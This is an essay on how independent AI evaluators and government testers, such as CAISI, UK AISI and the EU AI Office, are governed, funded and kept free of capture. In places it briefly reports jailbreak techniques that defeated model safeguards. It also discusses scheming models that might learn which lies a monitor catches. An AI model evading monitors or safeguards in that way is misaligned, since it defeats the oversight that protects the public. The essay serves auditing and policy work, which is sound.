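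The next year CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also did not have to act on the results. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download and run them. Using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, CAISI got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

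A public tester without legal powers can thus publish most freely about models that anyone can examine, and needs a developer's help to test those that outsiders know least about. In the United States this also suits the government's interests, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results may well be right, but an unfavourable report on an American model would be better evidence of CAISI's independence.

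### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the serious risks it poses. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can then require the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, and a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports. The hypothetical developer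 with $2 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has the powers to run a pass/fail regime, but it has no fixed threshold to apply. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the Code of Practice lets them define their own risk tiers. The Commission can reject a developer's judgement, but it has to argue each case.

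The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. This is a sensible way for a small office to learn, and a developer may fix a weak test faster if nobody is threatening it with a fine. But a successful dialogue may leave no public trace. An office that issued no fines could still be active, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was being patient or lenient. Supervisors can also find problems but fail to get them fixed in time, as happened with many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank.

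The office can get information without a developer's cooperation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. Another channel lets companies that build products on a developer's model report violations. These companies may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, but they also depend on its developer for their business.

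### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but most developers of the most advanced models have signed it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code specifies when a developer needs independent assessments (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

As a rule, signatories must have outsiders evaluate a model's serious risks in addition to testing it themselves. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, good information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. The developer chooses them and must give them enough access, information and time.

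One of the two exemptions lets a developer skip an outside evaluation of a given risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that already counts as a safe reference. This avoids paying for a full evaluation of every minor update. However, the developer makes the comparison, partly with quick benchmarks that may miss a new ability. A developer that does a poor job of drawing out the new model's abilities could wrongly conclude that it needs no outside evaluator, who might have corrected the mistake.

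The Code also exempts a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few dozen evaluators exist worldwide, so some developers may legitimately qualify for this exemption, but others could obtain it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office should therefore ask who applied and why none was appointed.

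A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office. Even when outsiders do the evaluation, the developer is the first to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the public may see only a summary.

### Influence without fees

Public testers can still have reasons to please developers. UK AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary access to unreleased models, so a harsh report could lose them access to the next model. METR has acknowledged the same problem. Governments have more bargaining power than a nonprofit because developers want their contracts and goodwill, but a public tester can use that power only if ministers support it.

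Recruitment also creates ties between the institutes and the AI industry, although these ties do not show that anyone softened a result. UK AISI has hired technical staff from leading AI companies, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Rishi Sunak, whose government founded UK AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year.

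Koivula and Tlaie point to a more direct conflict of interest, since people who leave AI companies often own shares they cannot yet sell. A tester with $2 million of such shares in a developer would lose $100,000 if a bad report reduced their value by 5%. A ban on owning shares would exclude some of the best candidates, so a public body might do better to disclose these interests and keep the tester away from that developer's models.

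Developers may also influence the test itself. The experts who drafted the EU Code held dedicated workshops with them, and in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to plan the vetting of new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that companies should not help design a review of their own products. Developers should not help set the pass mark, but they know a great deal about how their models fail, and a tester that refused all their advice would run worse tests. The tester could ask for their advice in writing and publish it.

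Ministers who want investment are harder to manage. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary said the institute's work would not change and, at the same time, announced a partnership with Anthropic, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The partnership was partly intended to bring Anthropic's models into public services. The department responsible for testing those models was therefore also promoting them, much as Europe's national bank supervisors answered to governments that would have had to pay for a bad result.

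The Commission has a similar conflict, since it wants Europe to build and use more AI. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, although Lawfare notes that the proposal did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### The White House and its tester

CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus from safety toward innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the State Department has ordered its staff to use the term in emails, speeches and job titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official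 communications*).

The change of mission matters more than the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. That duty would make it awkward for the centre to publish a result that European officials could cite as a reason for stricter rules.

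The centre then lost two directors in a few months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026 before the administration pushed him out over his ties to the company. He had a real conflict of interest, but he might have managed it by staying out of decisions about Anthropic. Some officials thought his removal had more to do with the administration's feud with the company, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

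In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Earlier agreements with other developers had been renegotiated to fit CAISI's new directives. Within a week, the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the White House had ordered its removal while officials finished an executive order on the same subject.

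Trump signed that order on 2 June. He had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. An early draft would have made vetting compulsory, and a later one asked for 90 days of government access (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The final order rules out compulsory licensing or approval, and asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

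The request for access applies only to models that cross a cyber threshold, which the National Security Agency (NSA) sets with a classified benchmark. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the heads of the Treasury, the defence department and the homeland security department had to design the framework, mostly through their security agencies. NIST's role was limited to consultation. Crossing the threshold leads to early access for the government rather than a ban on release, so the test has no failing result.

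The administration's security officials wanted more say over testing. Others, including the White House adviser David Sacks, warned that an overzealous process would slow the release of new models, no matter who ran it. Hatheway had argued in May, before the order, that a review with no consequences would not be meaningful oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the work.

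Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score below the line, but that doesn't justify keeping the general rules secret too. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell caution from favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it disliked. His worry was plausible, because the defence department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company on national security grounds to stop foreigners from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Straight Arrow News. CAISI has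 no power to give such an order, but the government can restrict a model through other laws even when testing is voluntary. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot check whether it treats all developers alike.

### Who silenced CAISI?

Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

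The halt was not complete, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, after the instruction. One innocent explanation is that CAISI could test that model without handling an American company's secrets. The exception also suited a government that wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI.

The evidence suggests that American developers did not want the reports stopped. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and later called for it to have more money and support. It may sincerely value the centre's work, and it may also prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay a release. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires deliberate action by the industry, and the known pressure here came from the White House. Pressure from either source has much the same effect on anyone who relies on the reports.

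That pressure has since grown. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute findings. Supporters expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Both could happen, and a larger budget would do little for the public if the results stayed secret.

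### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary testing has nevertheless produced published findings that reflect badly on a developer. The British and American institutes jointly reported that well-known tricks defeated the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on sale, and Anthropic continued to cooperate with government testers. The institutes were also testing unreleased models almost two years before the Commission could enforce its right of access. A willing developer can improve elicitation by explaining its tools and providing a version of the model without the usual restrictions, while one that is forced to cooperate may provide only the minimum required.

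UK AISI's report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack is weaker support for this argument. Anthropic had itself drawn attention to the model's hacking abilities and initially gave it to only about 50 organisations. The institute's result helped to confirm the danger but did not contradict the company.

A few published criticisms cannot show how many others remained private. Suppose a public body finds serious faults in five models but publishes only two of the reports. Those two are good evidence that it can criticise developers, but outsiders cannot see the other three. Each institute could list the models it has tested and state whether it released a report on each. This would reveal no technical secrets, and outsiders could see where a report was missing.

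## Proposed rules for the independence of AI evaluators

Private evaluators have also struggled to publish what they find. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. It had no right to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect a release. METR later wrote that people should not regard this work as an audit.

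Evaluators and researchers have since proposed rules on who may evaluate a developer, who pays, what the evaluator sees, what it may publish, and what happens after a bad result. They have given the last of these the least attention.

### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its launch. Another founding member was AVERI, which Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard, AEF-1, as covering independence, access and transparency, and notes that METR staff contributed to it, so METR helped to write rules it would have to follow.

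The comparison below uses the parts of AEF-1 that Brundage and colleagues cite.

| What AEF-1 asks for | What it would prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment does not depend on the result | A bonus for a pass | The hope of another contract |
| The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence | Hidden ties to the developer | Whether the ties are too close |
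| The contract specifies how the evaluator may use its access | Arguments and misuse after the work has begun | How much access the developer grants |
| The evaluator chooses its own measures, elicitation methods and criteria for success | An evaluator that only repeats the developer's chosen tests | Which models and records the developer provides |
| The evaluator is named, and readers learn the scope and the limits on access and publication | Readers mistaking a narrow test for a thorough one | What the evaluator would have found without the limits |

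AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure. SecureBio disclosed that it had received four days with Astra instead of five, which let readers discount the result but did not give SecureBio the fifth day.

A single evaluator cannot impose the standard on a developer, because the developer can hire another evaluator that accepts weaker terms. The standard would be effective only if every competent evaluator in a field refused such terms. The shortage of evaluators helps here, because two or three specialists can agree on a minimum more easily than fifty can.

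Developers have also written guidance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how outsiders should test a model's abilities and safeguards, and how to tell whether the results are valid. It differs little on these points from Brundage and colleagues, who also want tests that resemble real use and measure what they are meant to measure.

The bigger disagreement is over when outsiders should be involved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" to supplement their own. Brundage and colleagues want at least a basic outside audit of all frontier AI.

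### Who may evaluate whom

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts consider this a threat to independence. Most of the proposals leave the choice with the developer but restrict whom it can choose.

Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning any part of the company under audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. Apollo Research's *Our norms* is stricter and excludes any of its staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. Apollo's rule is better wherever someone without a financial interest can do the evaluation.

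Indirect holdings need less attention. Suppose an auditor has $100,000 in an index fund that has 5% of its money in the developer. A bad report that reduces the developer's value by 5% would cost the auditor $250. A strict ban on such holdings would exclude almost anyone with a pension and prevent very little bias.

Cooling-off periods would stop people from moving directly between a developer and its auditor. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then lead in name only while the subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would make this arrangement riskier for them, and there is evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results.

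Standard contracts are meant to prevent evaluator shopping. If every contract gave evaluators the same access and the same right to publish, a developer could not choose an evaluator for accepting less access or weaker publication rights. It could still choose the most lenient one. Developers sometimes do not disclose who evaluated their models, so outsiders may be unable to tell that shopping took place. A public register that listed each evaluation before it began would reveal when a developer had hired three evaluators but published only one report.

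### Why a 15% limit is hard to meet

Rules in other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that earns $3 million of its $20 million annual revenue from one developer would just meet the 15% limit. To meet the 10% limit without losing the client, it would need another $10 million a year from other sources.

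Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client but do not recommend a specific limit, because there are so few frontier developers. If an evaluator worked only for frontier developers and each paid the same amount, it would need seven clients to keep each one's share of its income within 15%, and ten to keep it within 10%. With five clients, each would provide 20%.

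A single audit could push a small evaluator over a 15% limit on revenue from one developer. A $1 million audit would provide 20% of revenue for an evaluator that earns $5 million a year. A large accounting firm with revenue of $5 billion could accept $750 million from one developer and still meet the limit, even if the team doing the audit had no other work. The rule would therefore favour large firms over the specialists who know most about frontier models. Applying the limit to both the firm and the team would be more useful.

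Evaluators could also earn money outside frontier AI, or the limit could start higher and fall as the market grows. Selling consulting to the same developers would defeat the limit's purpose, and Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept strictly separate from such work.

### Four ways to pay

AI assessment organisations currently get most of their money from philanthropy and from developers. The main options have different weaknesses:

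| Source of money | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees from the developer | None | The developer can take its business elsewhere |
| Philanthropy | Dependence on fees | Donors can withdraw, and the evaluator still needs access |
| Government | Dependence on fees | Ministers can cut the budget or suppress a report |
| A pooled levy on developers | Dependence on one developer's fee | Developers may jointly control the fund |

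METR takes no fees, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. A limit on revenue would not cover such gifts. If an evaluator received $20 million in donations and $3 million worth of free tokens from one developer, it would have no fee income from that developer, but 13% of its income would come from the developer if the tokens were counted.

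Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to fund the number of assessments needed. They propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

Such a fund could be cheap for developers. Suppose eight developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, and each needed $5 million of auditing a year. A levy of 0.04% of revenue would cover the $40 million total. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would pay $800,000, so the largest companies would subsidise the smaller ones.

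Starting the fund through an industry body would get money to evaluators without waiting for a law. But developers as a group may prefer lenient evaluators, and a company that disliked a report could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy with trustees from outside the industry would be much safer. The fund should also assign evaluators to developers, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors.

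Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work best for ordinary business losses. If an insurer's liability stops at $500 million, a disaster that does $10 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $500 million, so the insurer has little reason to pay for research into the difference. Large customers could pay instead, but they would mostly care about failures that affected them.

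In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues declined to choose among these models because there was so little evidence about how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before auditing grew much larger. That urgency seems justified, because a big industry that depends on direct fees would have the money and the motive to resist change.

### How much an auditor can rule out

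An honest, well-paid auditor can still miss a problem if it sees too little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusion. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume significant early investment.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
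|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly outside access to one system and limited internal information | Differences between policy and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access to key systems, sample logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
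| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and short-notice inspections, usually with government involvement | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

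If a developer secretly trained a model that it never planned to sell, an AAL-1 auditor would test the public product and never learn about the secret model. An AAL-2 auditor might notice an odd log entry, but only if the sample included it.

At AAL-3 the auditor would also check how the developer had used its computing power. A developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records account for only 8.5 million, the auditor needs to find out whether chips were idle or training something during the other 500,000. An AAL-4 auditor would also check the hardware, in case the developer had forged the records.

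Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In its work inside Anthropic, METR has much of the access that AAL-2 calls for. That access does not meet AAL-3, which requires full access to every model, because Anthropic withholds the model architecture.

People could mistake the levels for safety grades. An AAL-3 audit might conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. Anyone who publishes an audit's level should therefore publish its conclusion beside it.

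Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Financial auditing has similar rules. The rule would give developers a reason to cooperate, which disclosing the refusal alone may not. Some refusals are legitimate, for instance when privacy law protects the data, so the proposal also calls for fair arbitration.

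### Checking the training as well as the model

Apollo Research argues that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Evaluators would examine versions of the model saved at different stages of training, the tasks and rewards used, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

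Suppose a model lies in 4% of tests halfway through training. The developer penalises every lie that its monitor catches, and the finished model lies in none of the same tests. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned which lies the monitor catches. It is hard to tell which by testing only the finished model. An assessor with the training records could run tests that the monitor never covered on earlier and later versions of the model, and look for when the behaviour changed.

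Apollo intends to sell or provide such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. The technical argument for them is still strong, particularly as models get better at recognising tests.

Apollo's current work at OpenAI applies this idea to specific claims, such as that training did not encourage subversion. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders have mostly assessed models in general terms, partly because developers' claims have been too vague to verify. But a developer that writes its own claims can leave out the awkward ones. The evaluator should be able to add claims and to publish any that the developer refuses to have tested.

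### Interviews, redactions and lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an engineer can contradict the official account without a manager listening. Prompt publication matters because a warning about a model is of little use once the developer has replaced that model.

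Brundage and colleagues add protections against companies pressuring auditors over drafts. A company could correct factual errors at set points, and the auditor would document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. If the company published a summary, the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions; Transluce's published terms with OpenAI don't specify how to resolve them.

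*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out reporting principles meant for developers and governments as well as private evaluators. Common reporting rules would make it easier to compare a developer's account of a test with an outsider's, and would stop developers from demanding more openness of their critics than of themselves.

An evaluator with the right to publish may still be afraid to use it, because a developer whose shares fell after a bad report could sue, and most evaluators have far less money for lawyers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a limited legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, and they rightly oppose blanket immunity.

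### Consequences for developers and auditors

None of these proposals would automatically stop a release after a bad result. The closest is Brundage and colleagues' idea of a live certificate, which would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed significantly, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. This would stop a developer from relying on an old pass for a new product, but it would matter only if customers or regulators cared about the certificate.

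Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them before buying AI for defence or health services. Brundage and colleagues describe a rule that would specify the auditor's accreditation and the audit's scope and level of assurance. The rule should also specify an acceptable conclusion, because otherwise a developer could qualify even if it failed the audit.

The proposed penalties for auditors are clearer. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US nonprofit created by law after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as a form of back-check.

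One measure of quality would be whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Simple agreement can be misleading when most results are passes. Suppose two auditors each pass 80% of cases and agree on 80% of them. If each had passed the same share at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time:

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the greatest improvement possible. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, so the agreement is much weaker than the 80% figure makes it look. Even high agreement would not prove that the auditors were right, since both might be lenient in the same way, so the oversight body would also need test cases whose faults it already knew.

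The industry could capture this body too. To make that harder, Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside AI and auditing significant representation on its board, draw its funding from several sources, and let several governments appoint and remove members. International appointments would help the board resist pressure from any one government, though they might produce a board that rarely agrees. In the American precedent, public companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this kind of oversight polices the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

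### What these rules would cost

A $1 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $2 billion in revenue, and 10% for a start-up with $10 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might abandon a product because they could not manage even a basic audit. A pooled levy would reduce that problem, and a threshold based on risk would exempt firms whose models could do little harm. Cost is therefore a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, for whom delay may matter more than the fee.

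The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. If an AAL-2 audit took five people four months, 300 people working only on these audits could complete 180 a year. Continuous auditing would occupy 240 of the 300 if it took 30 people at each of eight developers. Basic audits of every developer therefore look feasible now, but the most thorough audits would leave few evaluators to do research or work for governments.

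In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that METR's six staff cannot audit a company of Anthropic's size, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He wants the number of evaluators to rise with the models' abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do part of the work. That would increase the supply of evaluators, though many graduate students hope for jobs at the companies they would be auditing.

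Developers also worry about leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes confirmation requests for new logins, escalation of any alert unresolved for 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Developers can reduce the risk further by having evaluators work on company premises or on monitored computers. In a more ambitious approach, the evaluator runs tests inside a secure system that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

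Some of the rules would make leaks more damaging. A 15% limit on revenue from any one developer pushes an evaluator to work for at least seven, so one break-in could expose the secrets of all of them. Keeping each client's information with a separate team would help but require more staff. Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would avoid this problem, because an evaluator could work for just two developers without depending on either for its income.

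The remaining objection is that detailed rules will turn audits into form-filling. If a rule requires interviews with ten employees, an auditor in a hurry can interview the ten who are easiest to reach. Detailed rules also go out of date, because AI abilities can change within months while formal standards often take years to write. Looser rules would leave good auditors free to follow the evidence, but lenient auditors could use that freedom to avoid it.

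Brundage and colleagues try to reconcile the two by fixing the goals and letting the methods change. They also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria in advance. Registration would have to let auditors add a test when they discovered something unexpected, provided that they explained in the report when and why they added it.
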